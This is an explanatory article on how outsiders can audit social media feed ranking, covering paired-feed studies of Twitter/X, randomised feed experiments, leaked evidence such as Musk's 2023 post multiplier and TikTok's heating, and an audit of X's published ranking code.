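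The design also records a single moment. It compares a ranked feed shaped by years of the user's activity with a chronological feed that most users never look at. It doesn't show how people would behave after a month without ranking.

### Who gained and who lost on Twitter in February 2023

Efstratiou and colleagues used these recordings to compare accounts instead of posts. About 77% of the 806 participants leaned left, which would have exaggerated the reach of accounts popular on the left. The researchers therefore matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, education, income, race, gender and reason for using Twitter. The table shows how many of these 376 people had each account in their feed.

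| Account | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 | +85 |
| Hodgetwins, conservative commentators | 11 | 50 | +39 |
| Jack Posobiec, right-wing activist | 31 | 63 | +32 |
| The American president's official account | 74 | 68 | −6 |
| New York Times | 56 | 23 | −33 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 | −40 |
| The Onion, a satirical site | 46 | 3 | −43 |

Musk appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 participants, or almost half, and in the chronological feeds of 94, or a quarter. His amplification ratio, which is his reach in the ranked feed divided by his reach in the chronological one, was 1.9.

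This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only people who had Musk in just one of their two feeds matter here, because the others show no difference between the feeds. The published totals don't show how many such people there were, but there were at most 273, if nobody had him in both feeds. If ranking made no difference, each of those 273 people would be equally likely to have him in either feed, and a split as uneven as 179 to 94 would occur less than once in a million. If some people had him in both feeds, the difference would be even less likely to arise by chance.

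The losses need to be compared with the average loss, because the recorded ranked feeds held fewer posts than the chronological ones and repeated the same accounts more often. If we count each account once for each person who saw it, the chronological feeds contain about 31,900 sightings and the ranked feeds 17,700, so the average account lost about 45% of its viewers. The Associated Press lost 77% and The Onion 93%, far more than the average. The president's account lost only 8%, so it gained relative to most accounts.

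Besides Musk's own politics, the mix of accounts in ranked feeds also suggests a lean to the right. Efstratiou and colleagues used the accounts each participant followed to calculate how many right- and left-leaning accounts to expect in that person's ranked feed. Democrats saw about twice as many right-leaning accounts as expected, independents 31% more and Republicans 13% more. All three groups saw fewer left-leaning accounts than expected, with a shortfall of 14% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans.

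The researchers classified an account as right-leaning if clearly more than half of its followers in the sample were right-leaning. By this rule, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, counts as right-leaning. The label describes an account's audience, and some accounts with this label seldom post about politics.

The regression that removed the advantage of right-leaning accounts also showed that accounts got less exposure, whatever their politics, if they had a business or government badge, posted more about politics, or posted many outside links. Newspapers and news agencies tend to have all three traits. An editor who complained in 2023 that Twitter was hiding the paper's posts would probably have been right that its reach was lower and that ranking was responsible. But the complaint would have failed on the third claim, that the platform had singled out this paper, because news organisations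 in general were affected in the same way.

Together, the traits explained about a quarter of the variation between accounts, so an individual account could gain or lose a lot for reasons the model does not include.

### Controlling for the owner's attention

With Musk's attention and other factors held constant, leaning right had no effect on exposure (p = 0.92), though leaning left still reduced it. But Musk's attention may have been part of the favouritism that critics suspect, in which case this result does not rule out that Twitter favoured right-leaning accounts.

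An invented example shows the difficulty. Musk has replied to 17 of 100 right-leaning accounts and 4 of 100 left-leaning ones, roughly the proportions in the real data. The ranking's only effect is that each account he has replied to reaches four more participants. The average right-leaning account then gains 17 × 4 ÷ 100 = 0.68 participants, over four times the 0.16 gained by the average left-leaning account.

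Now the auditor controls for Musk's attention. Accounts on both sides gain four if he has replied to them and nothing if he hasn't. The measured effect of leaning right disappears, even though the platform has in practice given the right an advantage.

The regression cannot distinguish between Musk's replies bringing those accounts new readers, as any celebrity's would, and an engineer writing a rule that favours accounts the owner likes. The flag for Musk's own posts in Twitter's 2023 code does not show which explanation is right, because it does not cover the accounts he replies to.

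Musk's attention to certain accounts may also result from a boost. He presumably finds many of the posts he answers in his own ranked feed, so if the platform had first boosted a group of accounts for some unrelated reason, he would have seen and replied to them more. Holding his attention constant would then subtract part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

A mediator is a factor that lies on the path from cause to effect. Controlling for one removes part of the effect being measured, unlike controlling for a confounder, which removes a false explanation. Posting style is arguably a confounder here, because authors choose it, but it could also be a mediator if authors learned to post angrily because the ranking rewards it.

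An auditor can handle this by publishing the gap twice, with and without the doubtful control. The difference shows how much of the gap is associated with the owner's attention. Efstratiou and colleagues counted any reply or repost by Musk from 28 October 2022, the day after he bought the company, to the end of the recordings, but did not compare an account's exposure before and after his reply or repost. With paired feeds recorded every week, an auditor could also check whether an account's ratio rose after his first reply or had been rising already.

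### Which posts ranking picks from followed accounts

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected a more recent set of paired feeds from X for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (PNAS, 2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and used an extension to collect each person's For You and Following feeds. They did not assign anyone to a feed, so the study is not a randomised experiment.

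The researchers wanted to know whether the ranking favours posts that agree with what users say they care about. Participants rated 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a list by psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgments scored each post for the same values. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated how strongly each value was associated with a post's appearance in the For You feed.

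Posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules or the safety of society did best, while those that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature did worse than average. The researchers compared these results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Average rank correlation |
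|---|---|
| Posts from the accounts they follow | 0.30 |
| What For You favours, all users | −0.15 |
| What For You favours, Democrats | −0.23 |
| What For You favours, Republicans | −0.04 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and the ranking then leans slightly against those values. A second round of the study gave almost the same figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The gap between the parties therefore looks more reliable than the claim that the feed also works against Republicans' values.

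Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the gap. Participants liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and Twitter's 2023 code gave predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. A Democrat who argued under a conservative post would then see more conservative posts. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of these, which would be about 65.

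In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the work observational and gave a rival explanation, that X may simply contain more right-wing posts. Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, answered that the site had once favoured replies but no longer did. He wrote that in July 2026 X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. This change is probably related to the boost for mutuals he announced that month. Outsiders could test the claimed reduction by recording the same people's paired feeds again and comparing them with the 2024 ones, but they can no longer record feeds from June 2026, the month before the change.

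For accusations by single accounts, the study serves mainly as a warning. A charity that posts about kindness may find that fewer of its own followers see its posts than see those of a commentator who posts about crime. This would not show that X had acted against the charity, since any author with similar posts would expect the same result.

### Random assignment inside Twitter

Random assignment controls for more than a paired recording can. If a lottery decides who gets the ranked feed, the two groups start with the same tastes, follow lists and habits on average. They then use their feeds for weeks or years, so the comparison includes how people adapt, such as by unfollowing a relative who fills a chronological feed with political posts.

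Huszár and colleagues analysed the largest such experiment. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on the chronological one. The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, measured the reach of politicians in seven countries in 2020. In six of them, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%, compared with the chronological feed.

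When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and how much the ranked feed amplified them. One reason may be that amplification varied enormously between individuals, which can hide a modest difference between parties. The way reach is counted may also contribute. A party's reach counts everyone who saw at least one of its politicians, so it depends on how much those politicians' audiences overlap.

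Suppose each party has two politicians. In the chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 of 1,000 users, and no user sees both politicians from the same party. In the ranked feed, each politician reaches 200 users.

| | Each politician, chronological | Each politician, ranked | Party, chronological | Party, ranked | Party ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, separate ranked audiences | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 2 |
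| Party B, identical ranked audiences | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

All four politicians have a ratio of 2, yet the ranked feed doubles Party A's reach and leaves Party B's unchanged. The algorithm can therefore favour Party A while treating these politicians alike, so a senator cannot use even a well-established party-wide gap as evidence about her own account.

The experiment has another limit that a larger sample would not remove. Users on the chronological feed still follow people who use the ranked one. If ranking makes a post popular, those people repost it, and it also appears in chronological feeds. This pulls the ratio towards 1, so Huszár and colleagues' figures may understate the effect of ranking.

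### Seven weeks on X in 2023

Unlike Twitter's experiment, the one Gauthier and colleagues ran did not need the company's cooperation, because by 2023 X let users choose between the For You and Following feeds. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished it. Among those whose screens the researchers could check, 89% were using their assigned feed.

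The study combines two of the designs, and its results have different strengths. The figures on what each feed contained come from paired recordings, in which an extension run by 784 people at the start and 599 at the end captured the first 100 posts of both feeds.

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
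| By news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The loss for news organisations is by far the largest change, and it matches the 2023 Twitter data for the Associated Press and the New York Times. Conservative posts gained about a sixth, but liberal posts were about twice as common in the ranked feed, so counting posts without a baseline would have suggested that X favoured liberals.

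About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Those randomly switched to the ranked feed became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% interval 0.5 to 7.0). They also moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party allegiance did not shift. Participants switched from the ranked to the chronological feed hardly changed.

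Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people had started following. Someone who follows activists because the ranked feed recommended them still sees their posts after switching that feed off. The researchers could not rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ in some unmeasured way and react differently to the same posts. The subgroup is also fairly small, at about 1,200 people.

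At the end of the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the ranked feed with those of people they had kept on the chronological one. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in the first group's feeds, which implies about 15% for those who stayed and 24% for those who switched. This gives auditors a direct measurement of a problem that Lum and Lazovich could only simulate.

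Suppose the ranked feed showed everybody 27% conservative posts (an invented figure). An auditor who recorded paired feeds from the first group would divide 27 by 24 and report a ratio of 1.1, but would get 1.8 from the second group. Seven weeks of ranking would have hidden most of the effect by changing the baseline. The size of this shift is uncertain because there are only 599 recordings and the researchers advise caution with this part of the study. The direction of the shift suggests that paired feeds from long-standing users of a ranked feed underestimate the effect of ranking.

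### When the platform changes during the experiment

Researchers who experiment on a platform study whatever algorithm the company is running at the time. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move some users of both platforms to a chronological feed. They found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. People on the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, which made the ordinary algorithm look like a useful filter.

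In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed its algorithm during the experiment. The company had introduced emergency measures around the election that cut misinformation in the ranked feed, so people on that feed may have seen less of it than usual. The comparison between the groups is still fair for those weeks, because the lottery assigned people to groups. But it does not describe Facebook's ranked feed before the emergency measures or after Meta withdrew them.

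The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources much more than the finding about attitudes, because Meta's measures acted directly on those sources. Gauthier and colleagues offer a different reason why switching a feed off might do little to change attitudes, and it would apply whether or not Meta had changed anything.

Meta knew the dates of its own changes, but outsiders had to reconstruct them. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have altered its algorithm during their seven-week experiment without their noticing. Auditors can reduce this risk by recording feeds throughout an experiment and checking for a date when the ranked feed's content and its difference from the chronological feed both change abruptly. Researchers who write one of the algorithms themselves don't have this problem with that algorithm. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*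 describes an experiment that compared a feed the researchers designed with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. After the election, users on the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those on the chronological feed.

### Why one account is harder

These studies give good evidence about classes of account, such as news organisations, activists and accounts with conservative audiences, but much less about a single complainant, mainly because one account appears in few feeds.

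Musk was an easy case because 94 of 376 people had him in their chronological feed. Suppose instead that an account normally reaches 1% of users a week and that a hidden restriction halves this. Among 376 users, its reach would fall from about four people to two, which could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, an experiment would need about 4,700 users in each group willing to let researchers record their feeds. For an account that reaches one user in 10,000, it would need about 470,000 in each group. University researchers cannot run an experiment of that size, though Twitter could run one on its own users.

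Comparing paired feeds, as in the Twitter experiment, also won't reveal a visibility label that hides an account's posts in both feeds, unless the auditor checks the feeds against a list of everything the account published.

An auditor gets much better numbers by recruiting followers of the account instead of the general public. In a hypothetical example, 300 people who follow both Senator Smith and Senator Jones, a colleague who posts about as often on similar subjects, record both of their feeds for a week.

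| | Saw Smith | Saw Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 150 | 150 |
| Ranked feed | 60 | 120 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ranking reduces both senators' reach, but Smith loses 60% of hers and Jones only 20%. Both columns cover the same 300 people, so how often they open the app cannot explain the difference. If 40 of them saw both senators in the ranked feed, then 80 saw only Jones and 20 saw only Smith. If the feed were equally likely to show either senator, the probability of a split that uneven would be less than one in a million.

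Such a test would show that Smith's reach among her followers is lower than Jones's and that ranking is responsible. If Smith appeals for volunteers, she will get her most devoted followers, who react to her posts more than most and so may see more of them. It is better for the auditor to contact followers at random, without saying which account the audit is about. Ten comparison senators would also be far better than one, because any two politicians will differ somewhat.

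The test covers only followers, so it would miss an account's exclusion from recommendations to people who don't follow it, which was probably the most damaging part of the restriction on Mekić. It also would not show why the model ranks Smith lower. Her followers may have stopped replying to her, as can happen to any author, or her account may carry a label. The auditor can check the first explanation by comparing how people who saw both Smith's and Jones's posts reacted to each. To check the second, Smith has to obtain the platform's records on her account.

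## Weighing leaks, insider reports and published code

Recorded feeds can show that a model ranks Senator Smith below Senator Jones, but the reasons are in the company's records. Some of that information becomes public without a court order, when employees talk to reporters, someone leaks documents, or the company publishes its code. This evidence can be as misleading as a view count, because a genuine memo may describe a plan that nobody carried out, and genuine code may contain rules that the company stopped using years ago.

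An auditor can ask six questions about each item:

1. Is it authentic? A document that the company confirms is better evidence than an unnamed person's memory of one.
2. What date does it cover? Companies change their ranking often, so a rule from one month is weak evidence about the next.
3. Was the rule running? A proposal, or a setting that is switched off, changes nobody's reach.
4. Whom did it affect? A rule may name one account, describe a class of accounts or apply to everybody.
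5. How large was the effect? A rule can name an account and still barely change how many people see it.
6. Does an outside measurement agree? Someone with no access to the leak may have measured the same accounts in the same weeks.

Leaks tend to be strongest on whether somebody at the platform made a decision and weakest on whether reach changed.

### Musk's posts in February 2023

Musk's Super Bowl post got about 9.1 million impressions, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. At 2:36 the next morning, according to Platformer, Musk's cousin James Musk asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with an engagement problem. About 80 people worked on it, and Musk's deputies told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

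By the afternoon of Monday 13 February, the engineers had changed the live system so that Musk's posts skipped the filters that normally select content, had their scores multiplied by 1,000, and were exempt from a rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", though Platformer's sources said it applied only to Musk.

Platformer based its report on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. It quotes no statement from the company, but Musk's posts that week are consistent with the report. He posted a meme about force-feeding his tweets to users and asked people to wait while Twitter adjusted the "algorithm".

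The factor of 1,000 is a poor guide to the effect on Musk's reach. In the invented example where the top post scored 0.32, a factor of 1,000 would put any of his posts scoring above 0.00032 ahead of it, and a factor of 10 would do so for any scoring above 0.032. Platformer reported that engineers had reduced the factor by the time of publication, but his posts may have gained nearly as much from the smaller factor.

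The paired feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed date from 11 to 27 February, which is almost exactly the right period. Musk appeared in almost twice as many ranked feeds as chronological ones, which is consistent with a boost. But if the strongest version had applied to all users for the whole period, he should have appeared in nearly every ranked feed, and he appeared in fewer than half. The reduced factor could explain this, and so could a boost that mainly affected his followers. An auditor with the raw data could compare recordings from before and after 13 February, although few date from before the change.

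Platformer also reports an innocent reason for some of the engineers' work. Some internal estimates suggested that Musk's posts appeared less often than the system's rules implied, possibly because so many people had blocked or muted him. But fixing a fault would have helped every account with the same problem, and this code helped only Musk. The report is therefore strong evidence that all four claims were true for a few days in February 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the rise in his views in July 2024, because nobody outside the company knows how long the multiplier lasted.

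### Heating on TikTok

In January 2023 Forbes reported from internal documents and company sources that TikTok staff could raise a video's views by hand, a practice they called heating (summarised in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*). One document, the MINT Heating Playbook, described pushing a video into For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. Staff used heating to attract influencers and brands to the app. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own or their spouses' accounts, and in one case a video got more than 3 million views.

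TikTok confirmed the practice, which leaves little doubt that the documents were authentic and the tool was in use. A spokesperson said that the company promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. They added that only a few people could approve videos for promotion in the United States, and that these videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. According to the leaked document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily video views.

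The company's figure is a share of videos and the document's is a share of views, so both can be right. If For You feeds contain 100 million different videos in a day and produce 10 billion views, then 0.002% of the videos is 2,000 and 1.5% of the views is 150 million. Heated videos would average 75,000 views each, compared with 100 for videos in general. The company's figure may also cover only the United States, while the document's may cover the whole app.

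Nobody outside TikTok has measured heating, in which staff boost chosen videos, because viewers had no way to tell which videos had been heated. Heating could explain why a creator's rival suddenly gets a million views, but ordinary recommendation produces such hits every day. It is an even weaker explanation for a collapse in a creator's own views, because if heated videos take 1% to 2% of views, everybody else loses only about that much on average.

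### Shielding accounts from enforcement

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used leaked internal documents to describe cross-check, a Facebook programme that gave prominent users extra protection from its moderation rules. The programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. For some of these accounts, Facebook did not act on a post that appeared to break the rules until an employee had reviewed it. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and 56 million people saw them before Facebook removed them.

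Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, called criticism of cross-check fair but said the programme existed to enforce the rules more accurately on content that needed more understanding. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined cross-check at the company's request. The Board concluded in December 2022 that the programme served business interests more directly than Meta's stated commitment to human rights, and that decisions on protected users' content took more than five days on average. Meta later accepted most of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part.

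Meta's response and the Board's review answer the questions about authenticity, dates and whether the system was running. But they do not show that Meta's ranking favoured these accounts, because shielding an account by leaving up posts that would be removed from another account is different from boosting it by showing its posts to more people in the feed.

In an invented example, an ordinary politician and a protected one each publish 100 posts that would eventually get 10,000 views apiece, and five of each politician's posts break the rules. The platform removes the ordinary politician's five after 1,000 views each but leaves the protected politician's five up for days, so each of those gets its full 10,000 views.

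| | 95 permitted posts | 5 rule-breaking posts | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 950,000 | 5,000 | 955,000 |
| Protected account | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The protected account gets about 5% more views in total, but the two accounts' permitted posts do equally well. If the platform were boosting the protected account, its permitted posts would do better. An auditor can therefore tell boosting from shielding by comparing only posts that clearly break no rule. Shielding could still matter a great deal for an account whose most popular posts break the rules, as Neymar's case suggests.

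### Account labels in the Twitter Files

After Musk bought Twitter, he gave journalists access to its internal records, and they published a series of reports called the Twitter Files. In December 2022 one of them, Bari Weiss, published pictures of a staff screen showing labels on particular accounts. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, had the label "Trends Blacklist". The conservative commentator Dan Bongino had "Search Blacklist", and the activist Charlie Kirk had "Do Not Amplify".

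The company could hardly dispute the pictures, since its new owner had arranged their release. Its earlier managers had denied shadow-banning, which they defined narrowly. Kayvon Beykpour, a former head of product, objected that Weiss was treating every reduction in reach as a shadow ban. The dispute is over what "shadow ban" means, and the labels themselves are visibility labels in the ordinary sense.

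Later evidence also supports the existence of the DoNotAmplify label. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found rules for posts with this label in the code that the company published in 2023 and, unchanged, in its September 2025 release. The rules' names suggest that they drop labelled posts, but the code does not show why a post gets the label.

The pictures do not show how many views the accounts lost because of the labels. Outsiders should have been able to detect the effect of Bongino's label by searching for his account, but Kirk's may have lowered his reach without leaving such a trace. Weiss also showed only a few accounts, mostly on the right, and did not compare the shares of left-wing and right-wing accounts that had labels. If 2% of each group had labels, someone looking through right-wing accounts would still find plenty of examples. To test the claim of political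 bias, an auditor would need the labels for a random sample of accounts and the reason for each label.

### Facebook's feed change and Mother Jones

In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that in late 2017 Facebook planned a change to its feed to reduce political news. Policy executives worried that the first version would hurt right-leaning sites too much, so engineers redesigned it so that left-leaning sites, such as the magazine Mother Jones, were hurt more than originally planned. Mark Zuckerberg approved the change. Facebook replied that it had not made changes intended to affect individual publishers.

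Mother Jones then reported that a former Facebook employee had described an internal presentation naming the magazine among the sites that would lose from the January 2018 change and the conservative Daily Wire among those that would gain. The magazine's average traffic from Facebook was 37% lower in the six months after the change than in the six months before it.

The fall matches the leak in date and direction. But Facebook had announced that it would show less news in general, so Mother Jones would have lost traffic under the first version too. If comparable publishers lost 30% (an invented figure), they kept 70% of their traffic while Mother Jones kept 63%, so its relative change would be 0.63 ÷ 0.70 − 1, or −10%. Even that figure would not isolate the effect of the redesign, which also affected the other publishers. Only Facebook's own forecasts for the two versions could show how much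 reach the decision shifted.

The reply and the leak are also compatible. A presentation can name a magazine as an example of a rule's results even if the rule refers only to a type of content. In that case the third claim fails in its strict form, because other sites with similar content would have lost reach too. The case for the fourth claim is stronger, because executives who approve a design after seeing which side it hurts have made a decision about reach, even if the code never mentions a publisher.

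### Palestinian news outlets

In December 2024 the BBC combined measurements from outside the company with leaked documents. It compared engagement with news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before and the year after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The last column of this table applies the formula for relative change to the BBC's figures, treating the Palestinian outlets as the suspected accounts.

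| Group | Change in engagement | Palestinian outlets relative to this group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Palestinian outlets | −77% | |
| 20 Israeli outlets | +37% | −83% |
| 30 Arabic-language outlets elsewhere | nearly +100% | about −88% |

The Arabic-language outlets are the better comparison because they share a language and a subject with the Palestinian ones. Engagement is a weaker measure than reach, but staff at Palestine TV gave the BBC figures showing that the number of people who saw their posts had fallen by 60%.

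The war is a serious confounder because many readers in Gaza lost electricity, internet access or their homes, while interest in the war grew elsewhere. Comparing only readers outside Gaza, before and after the attack, would remove much of this problem, but it requires figures that page owners or Meta hold.

The BBC's documents showed that within a week of the attack, Meta had made Instagram's moderation of comments by Palestinians more aggressive. Meta confirmed the change and said that it had responded to a spike in hateful content and had since reversed the measure. It denied that it had deliberately suppressed a particular voice.

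The rule was authentic, was in use and singled out a group, but it applied to comments on Instagram. It does not explain the large measured fall in how many people saw news pages on Facebook. The documents make it more believable that Meta also treated Palestinian pages differently, because they show that the company was willing to use such measures. A document about how Facebook ranked pages in the same months would connect the two.

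### Flags that named Musk and the two parties

Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed on 31 March 2023. DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* reported that Musk promised the next day that more would follow within weeks, until the public could see "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet". Fortune (2023) described the release as Musk's answer to people who suspected shadow bans. Readers quickly found flags that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used them only to collect statistics, and it soon deleted them from the public copy.

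Efstratiou and colleagues also think that the flags were probably for testing and monitoring. An outsider can check this by tracing every place where the code uses each flag. A flag that leads only to a counter only measures something, but one that leads to a score, a filter or the ranking model can change what people see.

Bekavac and Mayer ran this kind of check on a newer label in the 2025 code. When a setting is on, the Grok language model marks each post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and they found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. However, the system can log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received. Services outside the release could read the label or the logs, so the check supports X's explanation but does not prove it.

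Even a flag that only measures an account's reach can change that reach if managers act on the measurements. Suppose engineers test 20 changes to the ranking, and by chance ten raise Musk's reach by 2% each and ten lower it by about as much. If they adopt all 20, his reach ends up about where it started. If they drop every change that lowers his reach, it rises by about 22% (1.02 multiplied by itself ten times). No line of the finished code would favour him. The evidence would be in the records of which tests the company abandoned and why.

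The published code can neither confirm nor rule out Platformer's report. The flag shows that the software could recognise Musk's posts, as a multiplier would require. But engineers could have removed any multiplier during the six weeks before the release, or stored it in a settings file that wasn't released.

### What X has published since

| Date | What the company published | What outsiders still lacked |
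|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for For You, with some ranking weights in a readme file | The trained model, its inputs and the data |
| September 2025 | An update that connected Grok to ranking and moderation | The working weights, the models and Grok's prompts |
| January 2026 | Rewritten code for a ranking model based on Grok | The working weights |
| May 2026 | Software that runs the whole process from start to finish | The working weights |
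| August 2026 | The working weights, the filtering code and a tool that shows users their labels | Users' data, the prompts and proof that X runs this code |

Musk promised in January 2026 to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). He also admitted the algorithm was "dumb". *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (heise) described the release as transparency with gaps. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release did not help people understand how X works in 2026.

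Much of that criticism concerned missing numbers, and X has answered part of it. On 13 August 2026 it added the weights it says it uses, along with the code that filters posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security site, judged this release far more informative than the earlier ones. According to Social Media Today, X said it wanted users to be able to find out whether it was holding back their posts. Users can now answer some general questions from the code, such as whether X penalises a post when it predicts that a viewer will block the author, but few questions about a particular account.

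The date of published code matters as much as its contents. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the original public code, in July 2023 and September 2025. Anyone who uses the September 2025 code to explain a fall in reach early that year assumes that the rules were the same months earlier. X has also left some doubt about which code is current, because its help pages still referred to the older collection when Bekavac and Mayer did their audit.

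### Following the code backwards

The 2025 release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished feed and worked backwards. They listed the parts that X had publicly described as live or new and found where the feed's code used each one. They set aside anything the running system never reached and traced the rest to the source of its information. In 13 places the tracing led outside the published code, and they recorded these as dead ends. They also sorted the system's components into four classes.

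| Class | What the release contains | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic without the numbers in use | The 30 ranking weights | 3 |
| III, interface only | A request to a system outside the release | The ranking model | 6 |
| IV, opaque | Little more than a name | The table of "evergreen" posts | 4 |

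All 30 weights in the 2025 code defaulted to 0.0. Those values would make every post's weighted sum zero, so X must have been using other numbers. The multipliers had more realistic defaults. A reply by an author whom the viewer does not follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 for being out-of-network and by 0.75 again for being a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the score. But X can change either multiplier without editing the published code.

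X's evergreen table lists older or lasting content that can enter feeds by extra routes, but the released code doesn't show who or what chooses the posts. The list could be a harmless way to find good videos or X's counterpart to TikTok's heating. The new routes are off by default, and one is a test whose results the system throws away, so the code doesn't show that anybody has benefited.

Some published code that looks incriminating no longer runs. X's 2025 release contains three earlier versions of the For You process, whose files include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Someone whose posts link to a rival site could easily take this as proof of suppression. Bekavac and Mayer found that the current process never calls these filters. They write that without this check, their own audit would have reported mechanisms that X had abandoned. But the check follows only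 the connections in the published files, and X's live system may be connected differently.

### A boost that the feeds did not show

Published code and measured exposure can differ widely, as they do for Twitter's paid badge. Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. Efstratiou and colleagues had recordings from a month before the code's release, and think it highly likely that Twitter was then running the same or a very similar algorithm. They found that subscribers gained no more exposure in the ranked feed than unverified accounts.

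Twitter may not yet have been applying the multipliers in February, or may have been using different values. The multipliers may also have been active but raised subscribers' posts only to the level of everyone else's, because the model predicted fewer reactions to them. An auditor with only the code would have inferred a large advantage for subscribers, while one with only the feeds would have inferred that the badge had no role in ranking.

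By 2025 these multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. An author's paid badge was now one of the ranking model's inputs. The badge might raise an author's ranking, lower it or have no effect, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell which. They suggest asking X to score pairs of matched posts with the badge switched on and off, which would show its effect without X having to publish the model.

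### From published weights to one account's reach

Even simple published numbers can be misreported. By CSMaP's figures, a reply was worth 54 likes under the 2023 weights. But *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. Bekavac and Mayer also give 27, so CSMaP's figure looks like a mistake. X's published weights therefore cut the value of a reply from 27 likes to 10, a smaller reduction than CSMaP's figure implies. The blog helloai also attributes the 2023 weights to a "leaked" file, although the company had published the readme itself.

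An outsider can use the August weights to calculate how a rule change affects two kinds of post. In this example, the probabilities are invented, a like is worth 0.5 in both years, and the model predicts no other reactions.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative post | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
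| Well-liked announcement | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.227 | 0.21 |

The provocative post ranks first under the old weights but not under the new ones. Whether Senator Smith lost reach in this way depends on the probabilities that the model gave her posts for each viewer. The model calculated these from each viewer's private history, using numbers it had learned from users' past reactions. An auditor who trained a substitute model on public data would get different probabilities, which could easily change the order of two posts with close scores.

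The 2025 code has four filters, off by default, that can remove posts Grok has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The code also omits the instructions that tell Grok what counts as spam. The system stores one label per post, so a post that Grok misjudged once keeps the wrong label. An auditor who ran Grok again with the same instructions might get a different label, so only X's record of the label would show what happened to that post.

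### Proof that the published code is running

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that he also said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

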